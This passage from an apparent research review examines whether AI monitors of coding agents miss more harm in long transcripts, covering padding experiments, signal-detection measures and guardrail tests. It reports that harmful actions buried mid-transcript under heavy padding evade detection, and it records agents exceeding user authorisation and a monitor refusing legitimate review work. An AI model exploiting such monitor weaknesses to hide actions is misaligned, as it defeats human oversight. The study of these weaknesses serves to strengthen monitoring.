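Marwah and colleagues studied nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and ran most of their tests on OPT-2.7B. They analysed 27,405 of its answers to questions from three standard datasets. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then more slowly. On one dataset, a random answer from the most repetitive quarter had a higher index than a random answer from the rest about 98% of the time. The figure was about 95% for entropy alone and 31% for the attention signal alone. The attention signal's result is worse than guessing, although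 it has the largest weight in the index.

The index therefore mainly detects repetitive text. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and entropy partly overlap, that they did not validate the index for factual errors or other forgotten instructions, and that "fatigue" is an analogy. They also limited answers to 120 tokens, or about 90 words. A monitor that answers only yes or no writes too little for this kind of decline to develop. A monitor that reasons at length before its verdict could be affected, but short answers from small models can't establish that.

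Anthropic's experience with auto mode is more relevant. When Anthropic also gave the monitor the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on a test set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic says a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. The experiment changed both the transcript's length and its exposure to the agent's framing, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from length.

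### Monitors meet cases they were not built for

A monitor's hit rate can fall even if the monitor itself doesn't get worse. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful cases of the kinds its developers trained and tested it on, and 50% of unfamiliar kinds. If 10% of the harmful cases are unfamiliar, it catches 86% overall. If that share rises to 60%, it catches 66%. A graph of its hit rate over time would look like a vigilance decrement.

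On this view, length is one of many things that can make a case unfamiliar to a monitor. If developers tuned a monitor on sessions of fifty actions, a session of three thousand is a new kind of input. A new software tool or method of attack could reduce the monitor's accuracy as much, even in a short transcript. Kramár and colleagues, who built the probes for Gemini, treat long inputs as one of several changes in traffic that a probe has to handle.

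Anthropic's analysis of auto mode's misses supports this explanation. In most of the misses examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The monitor had found the relevant lines, so dilution is not the obvious cause. The evidence is limited because the set of real cases contained only about nine misses.

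Anthropic later worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Here, a longer context went with better detection, presumably because the monitor needed the added text. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, likewise found that monitors caught far more data leaks once their prompt named what to check.

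If poor fit is the cause, failures should also differ between models, because developers train them differently. In Chroma's tests, GPT models often gave confident wrong answers when the text contained misleading sentences, while two Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer. Marwah and colleagues found that among models with fewer than 3 billion weights, those with extra training to follow instructions deteriorated sooner. At around 7 billion weights, the pattern reversed. One chat model with 13 billion weights resorted to stock refusals. These models also differed in design and training data, so the extra training may not explain the results. Differences between models also don't rule out dilution, since some models may have learned to compensate for it better than others.

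This view partly resembles Dekker and Woods's objection to the Fitts list. A monitor's skill depends on the work, so it has no single level of skill to keep or lose.

Almost any failure can be attributed, after the fact, to unfamiliar input. To test this explanation, researchers have to specify beforehand which inputs are unfamiliar, for instance by recording the input lengths, tools and types of attack in the training data. They can then check whether the misses occur on those inputs and not on equally difficult familiar ones.

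### Where the predictions differ

The three views lead to different expectations about what would restore a monitor's performance and what would make it worse:

| | Machines do not tire | The context fills | The monitor is a poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fresh context restore detection? | There is nothing to restore | Yes, immediately | Only if the long context was the unfamiliar part |
| Does better training remove the decline? | There is no decline to remove | It helps, but very long inputs remain harder | Yes, for the conditions that the training covers |
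| Does the loss grow with exposure? | No | Yes, with the amount of text in the context | Not with exposure itself, only with unfamiliarity |

A fresh context is the easiest of these to test. A researcher can take a harmful action that the monitor missed in a long transcript and resubmit it in a new call, with only the lines needed to judge it. If the monitor now catches it reliably, the surrounding text caused the miss. That result would be consistent with the argument from fixed weights, since the input has changed, but it would refute the practical conclusion that a monitor is equally reliable throughout a session. If the monitor misses the action again, it probably does not recognise that kind of harm, and clearing the context will not help.

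To learn whether long inputs are hard in themselves or only unfamiliar, developers would have to train a monitor on many long transcripts, because recovery in a fresh context is consistent with either. If unfamiliarity is the whole problem, the loss should disappear at the lengths in the training data, and a monitor trained only on long transcripts might do worse on short ones. If dilution sets a limit, the same monitor should still do better without the irrelevant text. Anthropic explains context rot by both a lack of experience with long inputs and the number of token pairs, and more long training data would address only the first.

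Dilution depends only on how much text is in the context, so a monitor that reads short transcripts in separate calls should show no such loss even after a year. A poor fit can get worse over that year if agents and attacks change, regardless of the monitor's workload. A copy switched off all year would do as badly on the new cases as one that had judged a billion transcripts. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, recovered completely after half an hour's rest.

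## Do monitors miss more in longer transcripts?

Monitors miss more harmful actions in very long transcripts, at least with the leading models of early 2026. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the harmful action the same and change only the amount of harmless text around it. Comparisons between naturally short and long sessions mostly show the same pattern, but they are harder to interpret.

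### Adding harmless text around a harmful action

*Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger (May 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. Martin and Roger were concerned that existing tests were too short. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors rarely include any longer than 100,000.

Martin and Roger used two sets of transcripts. The first was ordinary Claude Code sessions to which they had added a single, obviously harmful action. The second came from MonitorBench, an existing benchmark in which a coding agent does something dangerous that is easier to overlook. They lengthened the MonitorBench transcripts by adding ordinary sessions either before them or both before and after.

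Each model read a whole transcript and followed instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review finished sessions. The instructions listed the kinds of behaviour to flag, recommended a suspicious but balanced reading, and required the answer to start with a yes-or-no verdict. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, so no model could score well by flagging everything.

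All three models missed the MonitorBench actions more often after 800,000 tokens (about 2,000 pages) of harmless activity than when they read the same transcripts without it. They missed 2 to 30 times as many, depending on the setup. The obvious actions also became much harder to detect in long transcripts, and no model caught all of them.

This comparison is close to the fresh-context test in the previous section. The models recognised many of these actions in a short transcript, so unfamiliarity with the kind of harm cannot explain the extra misses. The cause could still be diluted attention or a lack of training on long inputs.

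Auto mode's detection rate stayed steady in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but the transcripts it read were probably far shorter, so that result does not contradict these findings.

### What a thirtyfold increase means

A ratio of miss rates can be large simply because the monitor was very good to begin with. Suppose that three monitors all miss 30% of harmful actions in long transcripts:

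| Misses in short transcripts | Increase | Misses in long transcripts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 times | 30% | falls from 99% to 70% |
| 3% | 10 times | 30% | falls from 97% to 70% |
| 15% | 2 times | 30% | falls from 85% to 70% |

All three are equally unreliable in long transcripts, and the one with the most alarming ratio was the best of them in short ones. If a monitor's miss rate starts at m and rises r times, its hit rate falls by

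m × (r − 1)

A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so a thirtyfold increase is possible only for a monitor whose miss rate started at about 3.3% or less. If a monitor already misses half of all harmful actions, its miss rate can at most double.

Small starting rates are also hard to measure. A monitor that misses 1 of 100 short transcripts and 30 of 100 long ones has a ratio of 30, but one more miss among the short transcripts would halve it to 15. The range from 2 to 30 is therefore a poor guide to which model handles length best. Martin and Roger also consider comparisons between models less reliable than comparisons of one model with itself, because they did not measure false alarm rates precisely. Without precise false alarm rates, we also cannot tell from the extra misses whether the models became worse at discriminating or less ready to flag.

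Even a monitor that read every step equally well would have some reason to miss more. Suppose it rates each step on the scale of evidence from signal detection theory, with a d′ of 4, and flags a transcript if any step exceeds its threshold. Every harmless step is then another chance of a false alarm. To keep false alarms at 1% of harmless transcripts, the monitor needs a stricter threshold for longer ones:

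| Steps in the transcript | Hit rate at d′ = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

This effect could account for part of the loss on the subtler actions, but it is a poor explanation for the loss on the obvious ones. An action with a d′ of 8 would still have a hit rate above 99.9% at 1,000 steps.

### Position and reasoning

The models did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. In one setup without extended reasoning, detection fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens of harmless text came before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 came after it. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

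The text after an action seems to matter a good deal. When Martin and Roger cut a transcript off immediately after an obvious harmful action, the models could identify the action, even with all the earlier text still in place. But the increase of 2 to 30 times came from padding placed only before the MonitorBench transcripts, so earlier text can also hurt detection by itself.

Nelson Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in the middle of a text, but Chroma did not. Position may matter more when a model has only general categories of harm to look for, as it did here, than when it has a specific question to answer.

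Monitors usually had a higher hit rate when they reasoned, meaning that they wrote text for themselves before answering. The answer had to begin with the verdict, so a monitor that didn't reason had to decide as soon as it finished reading. A monitor that reasoned could first go back over suspicious steps, which may explain why the position of the action mattered less for these monitors.

A larger reasoning allowance did not always help. Opus 4.6 did not use the extra allowance, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the MonitorBench transcripts that began with padding.

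### How realistic the padded transcripts are

Padding keeps the harmful action and the correct verdict the same, so any change in the hit rate must come from the added text. But it also makes the transcript artificial. A padded MonitorBench transcript switches abruptly from one piece of work to another, which could make the harmful part stand out or make it look like a minor episode in an otherwise ordinary session.

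The other test set has no such joins, but the added actions were unrelated to the surrounding work, which probably made them easier to notice. In both sets, the harmful action took up only a short part of the transcript, so the results do not cover harm that becomes apparent only from many steps taken together.

In a real session, earlier text is usually relevant to what comes later. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) compares relevant and irrelevant padding in a related task, in which OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4 mini, audits software by following a written procedure. The agent passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context. With about 299,000 characters (very roughly 75,000 tokens), it passed 3 of 10, whether the padding was relevant or not.

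With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The agent also passed every run of a second task at every context length, so no single length marks where performance drops.

The fall from eight passes to three also exaggerates how much the agent overlooked. Even in the long contexts, it covered more than 92% of the requirements, but a few omissions were enough to fail a run. An agent that gets each of 24 independent checks right 99% of the time will pass all of them in 79% of runs. At 95% per check, it will pass all of them in only 29%. If a monitor with a long checklist became slightly less reliable on each item, its share of complete reviews could fall similarly steeply.

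### Sessions that are naturally long

Real long sessions aren't made by joining transcripts together, but they differ from short ones in more than length. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 sessions in which agents used tools such as search engines. In three of the four sets of tasks, failed sessions were longer on average than successful ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to agents that keep exploring when they are failing. A monitor might therefore do worse on long sessions because the tasks were harder or the agent's work was more confused.

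Human experts labelled all 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and Fan and colleagues tested how well 20 models could reproduce the labels. Step accuracy is the share of steps that a model labels as the experts did. First-error accuracy is the share of sessions in which the first step that the model labels as incorrect is also the first that the experts labelled as incorrect. A session without errors counts as a success if the model finds none.

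The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, had a step accuracy of 81.6% but a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake can make many later steps wrong, so it is easier to see that a session has gone wrong than to find the first mistake. A monitor that is supposed to stop an agent in time has to find that first mistake.

Fan and colleagues do not break these scores down by session length, but their four sets of tasks differ in average length. The best model's scores were:

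| Set of tasks | Average steps per session | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (research with web tools) | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL (software functions) | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

In the sets with longer sessions, the model labelled steps more accurately but found the first error less often. Neither trend is good evidence of an effect of length. Models tended to label too many steps as correct, which lowers their accuracy less in BFCL and τ²-Bench, where more of the steps are correct. Finding the first error in a longer session means choosing among more steps. The first-error trend isn't consistent across models either. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning found the first error in 69.2% of HotpotQA sessions and 65.6% of the much longer τ²-Bench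 sessions, but in only 49.2% of GAIA sessions. Over this range of lengths, the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

The decline is clearer in longer sessions. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, tried to locate the decisive error in failed sessions, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Their best method, using the model GLM-5.2, found the exact step in 45.8% of sessions with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of sessions with 33 to 130 steps. Guessing also gets harder in longer sessions, with a success rate of 3% to 9% in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one. Most of these errors were ordinary mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting harm.

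Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) examined harmful behaviour directly in *StepShield*. They generated short records of coding agents, 3 to 20 steps long, and marked the first harmful step in each harmful record. Their monitors read one step at a time, and only the first flag counted.

Their main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of flagged harmful sessions in which the flag came at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. If the harm begins at step 6, a flag at steps 6 to 9 counts as early, a flag at step 10 is too late, and a flag at step 5 is a false alarm. Harmful sessions with no flag are excluded, so the measure is not a hit rate.

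The early intervention rate fell with length for both a prompted language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a program that searches for 847 fixed text patterns:

| Length of session | Language model | Fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 71% | 34% |
| 9–14 steps | 59% | 26% |
| 15–20 steps | 47% | 18% |

A decline in the language model's reading probably doesn't explain this, because the model received only the current step and the five before it, so its input hardly grew with the session. The rate fell by a larger proportion for the pattern-matching program, which has no attention to dilute.

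The measure itself is harder to do well on in longer sessions. In a five-step session where the harm begins at step 2 or later, any flag from then on counts as early, because the session ends before a flag could be late. A longer session also tends to have more harmless steps before the harmful one. Only the first flag counts, so a false alarm on any of those steps means a later, correct flag is ignored.

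In the data behind this table, the language model flagged 36.4% of the harmless sessions, which corresponds to false alarms on about 3.5% of steps if every step is equally likely to cause one. The chance of flagging too early is then about 7% when two harmless steps come before the harm and about 25% when eight do. This difference may also partly explain why the model's early intervention rate was 68% when the harm began in the first quarter of a session and 49% when it began in the last quarter. Felicia and colleagues suggest instead that an early departure from the task contrasts more sharply with what a reader expects.

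The same model did much better on a separate set of 216 sessions, built from kinds of incident that the team had not used in development. It flagged only 5.6% of harmless sessions and had an early intervention rate of 89%. The *StepShield* results therefore show that timely detection is harder in longer sessions, but they are not good evidence that monitors read long transcripts less well.

### When length makes no difference

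Xu tested monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns and found that length had no effect in one condition. In that condition, a user of a service with many customers asked for a personal detail, the assistant stated one, and the monitor had to judge whether it came from another customer's data. Xu drew the user's own detail and the other customer's at random from the same small pool, so a transcript with a leak looked exactly like one without.

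Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate (h) and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets pass (1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate). This can be rewritten as

½ × [h + (1 − f)] = ½ + ½ × (h − f)

A monitor that guesses flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so h equals f and it scores 50%. To do better, it needs a gap between the two rates. The largest gap that any rule for flagging transcripts could achieve is called the total variation distance, or TV, and it sets a ceiling on balanced accuracy:

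½ + ½TV

The best possible score is 50% plus half of TV, the largest achievable gap. If harmful and harmless transcripts never look alike, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor would score 100%. If the largest gap is 40 percentage points, no monitor can score above 70%. If they look exactly alike, TV is 0 and no monitor can score above 50%.

TV was 0 in these sessions, and the monitors' average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. The transcripts did not contain the answer, so neither a fresh context nor a better model would have helped. The monitors were at chance from the start, which reflects a ceiling on performance rather than a vigilance decrement. Their steady scores are not evidence of resistance to length either, because they had no room to fall.

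Martin and Roger's padding works differently because it adds harmless text without removing any evidence. A monitor that could pick out the original transcript could ignore the padding and do as well as before. As the transcript grew, their models made less use of the same evidence.

Length did matter for some monitors when Xu supplied the missing evidence. Xu gave the monitors a second run of the same request, made with different data from the other customer in the system, and told them to block the reply if the two runs gave different values. Five of the seven models then stayed level or improved by up to 9 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance.

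Most of the seven models showed no decline on longer transcripts, but two declined severely. The average across all seven fell smoothly, which on its own would suggest a mild general decline. The two models' scores on short sessions did not predict their decline, so a company that tests its monitor only on short transcripts could choose one of them.

These results are compatible with Martin and Roger's. Xu told the monitors exactly what to compare, which is easier than looking for any kind of harm, and 64 turns of simple exchanges are far less text than 800,000 tokens. Xu also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison suggests that monitors don't necessarily miss more in moderately long transcripts, at least when they have a precise rule to apply.

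### Evidence from newer models

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of models released since mid-2026. Part of its benchmark is a set of 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made without asking. The monitor reads each session up to that objection, then has to identify the decision that needed the user's approval and cite the evidence for it.

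Sun and colleagues measured the evidence hit rate, the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one passage that human reviewers had confirmed as evidence. They divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The average fell from 66.7% in the shortest third (typical input about 9,000 tokens) to 42.2% in the longest (about 86,000).

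The same models also searched software projects for places where the code no longer did what its documentation described. Their average score for finding the right lines fell from 0.557 in the smallest third of the inputs to 0.429 in the largest third. The decline was smaller in a third test, where they looked for behaviour the documentation had left out.

These inputs differ naturally in length, so the longer ones may also be harder. They also contain more passages to choose from. Each third has only about 33 cases. A decision that needs a user's approval differs from an attack, although auto mode has to make similar judgments about what the user authorised.

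In one comparison using the same sessions, the evidence hit rate in the longest third of sessions rose by 10.8 percentage points when software first sorted the evidence into related groups. At least part of the shortfall in long sessions therefore comes from how the monitor receives the evidence, rather than from the difficulty of the cases.

Nobody appears to have published a padding experiment like Martin and Roger's on monitors that use models released since mid-2026. Those models may handle long inputs better than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it is unknown how many harmful actions they miss after several hundred thousand tokens of harmless activity.

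## Lost discrimination or a shifted threshold?

Monitors that miss more in long transcripts may have become worse at telling harmful from harmless activity, or they may only need stronger evidence before they flag anything. Studies that count false alarms as well as misses mostly find some loss of discrimination. The threshold often moves too, but not always in the same direction.

A developer can reset a shifted threshold, but lost discrimination calls for a better monitor or a better input, such as a transcript without the irrelevant parts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language models that check other models' work, that a single accuracy score doesn't show which repair is needed.

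### What the false alarms reveal

Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in short transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 2%, and only 60% in long ones. The false alarm rate in long transcripts shows what has changed:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 95% | 2% | 3.70 |
| Long transcripts, sensitivity lost | 60% | 2% | 2.31 |
| Long transcripts, threshold raised | 60% | 0.03% | 3.70 |

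If sensitivity has fallen to 2.31, restoring the 95% hit rate means accepting a false-alarm rate of about 25%. On a million harmless transcripts, that is roughly 250,000 false alarms instead of 20,000.

A researcher can separate these two cases with a fairly small test. If the monitor's actual false alarm rate is 2%, the chance of no false alarms in 150 harmless long transcripts is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore make the second row of the table unlikely. It would not prove the third row, because the actual rate could lie in between. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, d′ would be 2.83, and the test would still produce no false alarms nearly half the time.

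Hit rates alone cannot distinguish lost discrimination from a shifted threshold, so Martin and Roger's extra misses fit either explanation. A steady hit rate can also hide a loss of discrimination. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands as often late in a session as early on, but if it had also started to block more harmless ones, its discrimination would have fallen.

Some researchers also report the threshold as a number, the criterion c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how readily language models act, gives the standard formula:

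c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the harmless and harmful curves, and a higher value means the monitor flags less readily. In the example, c rises from 0.20 to 1.60 if the threshold goes up. But it also rises to 0.90 if sensitivity (d′) falls and false alarms stay at 2%, because the midpoint moves. A higher c is therefore weak evidence of a stricter threshold unless d′ has held steady.

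Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, using three small language models' confidence in their answers to factual questions. The curves had unequal widths in all 42 conditions. If a monitor's harmless curve were 60% as wide as its harmful one, a stricter threshold that cut hits from 95% to 60% would reduce false alarms to about six in a million. The usual formula would then show d′ rising to 4.6, although only the threshold had moved.

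If the monitor gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers don't need to fix a threshold. They can calculate the AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one (counting ties as half). In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) used the AUC to show that, at least for some rules, one model discriminated better with a short factual record of a session than with the full transcript.

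### Harmless transcripts with higher scores

The most striking evidence of lost discrimination comes from *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Yang and colleagues tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them.

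Yang and colleagues lengthened harmless transcripts from the SHADE-Arena benchmark by inserting extra email and file searches. The resulting transcripts ranged from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. The researchers then added a violation near the beginning, middle or end. The agent either paid an address almost identical to the right one, paid the wrong person for a role the user had named, split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, or ignored a restriction on how it could spend the money.

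The researchers made a harmless version of every harmful transcript by removing or correcting the violation. The monitor read each transcript in full and scored it from 1 (no suspicious activity) to 5 (extremely suspicious). The main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of the harmful transcripts minus the mean score of the harmless ones. If the monitor became equally more suspicious of every transcript, the gap would stay the same unless scores reached the top of the scale.

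With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank almost to zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, harmless transcripts sometimes had a higher average score than harmful ones. Resetting the threshold would not help much at those lengths, because if the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, any cut-off flags about the same share of each.

A shrinking gap is less conclusive when it stays above zero. Sensitivity is the gap divided by the spread of the scores, so a monitor whose scores all bunch around 3 could have a small gap and still rank most harmful transcripts above harmless ones. The gap alone also can't show which way the threshold moved. Yang and colleagues call the failure paranoia, but the gap would also close if harmful transcripts began to score lower.

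The collapse was sharpest for near-identical addresses and split payments. For the other two kinds of violation, discrimination was poor at every transcript length. This may be partly because, under the monitor's instructions, actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious unless the agent shared sensitive information externally or misused it. A monitor that applied this rule literally could overlook a payment to the wrong friend even in a short transcript.

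The padding also changed what the agent appeared to be doing. Yang and colleagues measured how far the mix of tools in each transcript departed from the original. For payments to the wrong person, the difference was zero at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 0.90 at 30,000 to 40,000. For near-identical addresses, it rose from 0.18 to 0.91 between the same ranges, about where harmless transcripts began to outscore harmful ones. The scoring guide treated information gathering with no apparent purpose as highly suspicious, and the padding consisted of searches that the task did not need. Harmless transcripts may therefore have scored high partly because the monitor followed the guide. Both twins contained such searches, so this doesn't directly explain why the gap between their scores closed, but the searches may have distracted the monitor from the one bad payment.

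An unusual mix of tools is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap also collapsed in the split-payment transcripts, where the mix barely changed with length. However, it is unclear how the longest of these transcripts grew past 50,000 tokens, since the originals typically had 20,000 to 30,000 and inserted material made up only 6% of the longest ones.

### Monitors that give no verdict

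A monitor can also fail by not answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any split-payment transcript of up to 40,000 tokens. It refused 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens and 87% of the longest. Yang and colleagues think the model misclassified a request to check for money laundering as a request to help with it. Refusals were most frequent on short transcripts, so they are not a case of performance declining with length.

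Refusals affect how a decline looks in the data. If the software lets an action through when the monitor gives no verdict, each refusal on a harmful transcript counts as a miss. If the software blocks the action instead, the same refusal counts as a hit, and a refusal on a harmless transcript counts as a false alarm. Neither way of counting refusals measures how well the monitor discriminates.

Unreadable answers cause the same problem, and they can become more common as texts get longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guardrails, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and counted an answer as wrong if the software could not interpret it. In texts of about 32,000 words, one guardrail, WildGuard, gave unreadable answers 40% of the time. Its false alarm rate appeared to rise from 16% to 43%, but most of the "false alarms" in the longest texts were probably unreadable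 answers rather than flags.

### Studies that count both kinds of error

Most of the results in the previous section don't show whether a monitor lost discrimination or shifted its threshold. Sun and colleagues measured whether monitors cited the right evidence, which has no matching false alarm rate. Xu's balanced accuracy combines hits and false alarms into one number, so either problem can lower it.

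*LongGuard* does allow it. Chen, Wu and Hu hid short harmful or harmless items in Wikipedia articles, varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, and reported both rates at each length. They tested 15 configurations, some of which were stricter and looser settings of the same guardrail. Eleven of them gave almost no unreadable answers. In all 11, hits and false alarms were both lower in the longest texts than in the shortest, as they would be with a stricter threshold. But the published rates also imply a loss of sensitivity in ten of them, with d′ falling by 0.7 to 1.1. Three examples:

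| Guardrail | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% → 15% | 8% → 2% | 1.83 → 1.05 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% → 33% | 15% → 5% | 2.19 → 1.24 |
| PolyGuard | 92% → 50% | 33% → 22% | 1.84 → 0.77 |

For Llama Guard 3, a stricter threshold alone would have reduced the hit rate from 66% to about 39%. The rest of the fall, to 15%, reflects lost sensitivity. The eleventh configuration, ShieldGemma, flagged nothing in the longest texts. With hits and false alarms both at zero, d′ cannot be calculated, so nobody can tell from these rates whether it could still discriminate. This is an extreme case of the floor effect that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe in people.

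A threshold can appear to move even when the decision rule stays the same. A guardrail answers "unsafe" when its internal score for that answer is higher than its score for "safe". In the six guardrails that Chen, Wu and Hu examined more closely, harmless padding lowered the "unsafe" score relative to the "safe" score for harmful items. If padding does the same for harmless items, fewer items of both kinds will pass a fixed cut-off, as if the threshold had been raised. Lowering the cut-off for long inputs would then recover some of the hits. These guardrails are small models trained mostly on short text, so the loss may be a different size in a large model that reads an agent's transcript.

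Some studies do not report false alarm rates but give enough information to calculate them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had three small models pick out the harmful sentences from numbered lists. They reported the share of sentences flagged (q), the share of flags that were correct (p) and the share of sentences that were harmful (r). The false alarm rate is then

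q × (1 − p) / (1 − r)

In a hate speech dataset where 38% of the sentences were hate speech, Llama 3 flagged 71% when it judged them one at a time. Only 48% of those flags were correct, so its false alarm rate was 60%. When given a list, it found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, but the total share it flagged was closer to 38%. Some of the extra misses therefore came from a stricter threshold, which here corrected overflagging. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful but not which ones.

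In other studies, more text made monitors flag more. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), six models reviewed an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. The models judged matched pairs of harmful and harmless plans at five lengths. In longer reviews, they caught more of the harmful plans but also rejected more of the harmless ones. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate was highest when they reviewed only one or two actions at a time.

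A looser threshold alone can shrink that difference, so a smaller difference does not prove that sensitivity fell. Longer plans also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, about 8% of harmless eight-action plans would trigger at least one.

*Beyond Accuracy* provides the clearest case of a threshold shift. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with or without an account of how another model had supposedly verified the recommendation. They wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one, while discrimination (d′) went from 2.42 to 2.68. The d′ values are imprecise because the models missed almost none of the bad recommendations (about four of 285 with no account and none with the most detailed), but the models clearly did not get worse at spotting errors.

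Length alone does not explain this shift, since the longest account caused no more false rejections overall than the second longest. The two Claude Opus models in the test barely changed. In this experiment, another model's assurances made some monitors reject more good work, whereas Anthropic worried that an agent's prose could persuade the monitor in auto mode.

### Whether the findings conflict

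Martin and Roger's monitors missed more harmful actions in long transcripts, while Yang and colleagues describe monitors that became too suspicious of harmless ones. The same loss of sensitivity (d′) could produce both results. Suppose two monitors start with 95% hits and 2% false alarms, and d′ then falls from 3.70 to 2.31 in both. If the first monitor's false alarm rate stays at 2%, its hit rate drops to 60%. If the second monitor's hit rate stays at 95%, its false alarm rate rises to 25%. Although the first would look inattentive and the second paranoid, both have the same d′.

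The two studies' instructions would push monitors in these directions. Martin and Roger's prompts held false alarms below 2%, so a loss of sensitivity would show up mainly as misses. Yang and colleagues set no such limit. They warned the monitor against flagging everything, but also told it to imagine having to justify a failure to flag. Some probes also flag too many long inputs, so over-flagging is not unique to prompted models.

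This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies used different models and different kinds of harm. Martin and Roger's longest transcripts were also about 16 times as long as a 50,000-token transcript. To test the explanation, researchers would have to run Martin and Roger's monitors on enough harmless transcripts of the same length.

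## Does a run of harmless items affect the next verdict?

A run of harmless items can affect a monitor's next verdict, but only if those items are still in its context. In experiments with language models as judges, a handful of earlier items changed some borderline verdicts, and longer runs had little further effect. Several of the models were also slightly stricter after approving items than after rejecting them, whereas a human watchkeeper becomes less likely to raise the alarm as a quiet watch goes on. But harm was much more common in all of these experiments than it is in real traffic.

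A run of harmless items could affect the next verdict only when one prompt or conversation holds many items. A developer can avoid the problem by sending each transcript in a separate call.

### Judging items in batches

Developers batch many items into one prompt to save money, since separate calls would each repeat the same instructions. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company* that AI vendors recommend batching for content moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time. Batching assumes that the verdict on one item does not depend on the others in the prompt.

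To test that assumption, Xie and Alanwar gave five small open models 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether social media comments were harmful, grading students' short answers, and rating reviews. Each prompt held 25 items, and the model wrote one verdict per item. When the researchers shuffled the same items into new batches, 11% to 22% of the decisions on harm and grading changed. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instructions, also changed some decisions, but reshuffling the batches changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

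Batching changed which items scored above the threshold, but this barely shows in average accuracy. The AUC changed by between −0.033 and +0.010, so the models still ranked items about as well as before.

Small changes in a score can reverse many decisions. Suppose that a share D of all the variation in a model's scores comes from the other items in the batch. If the model flags half of all items, and the scores follow a bell curve, two random batches will give an item different verdicts with probability

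arccos(1 − D) / π

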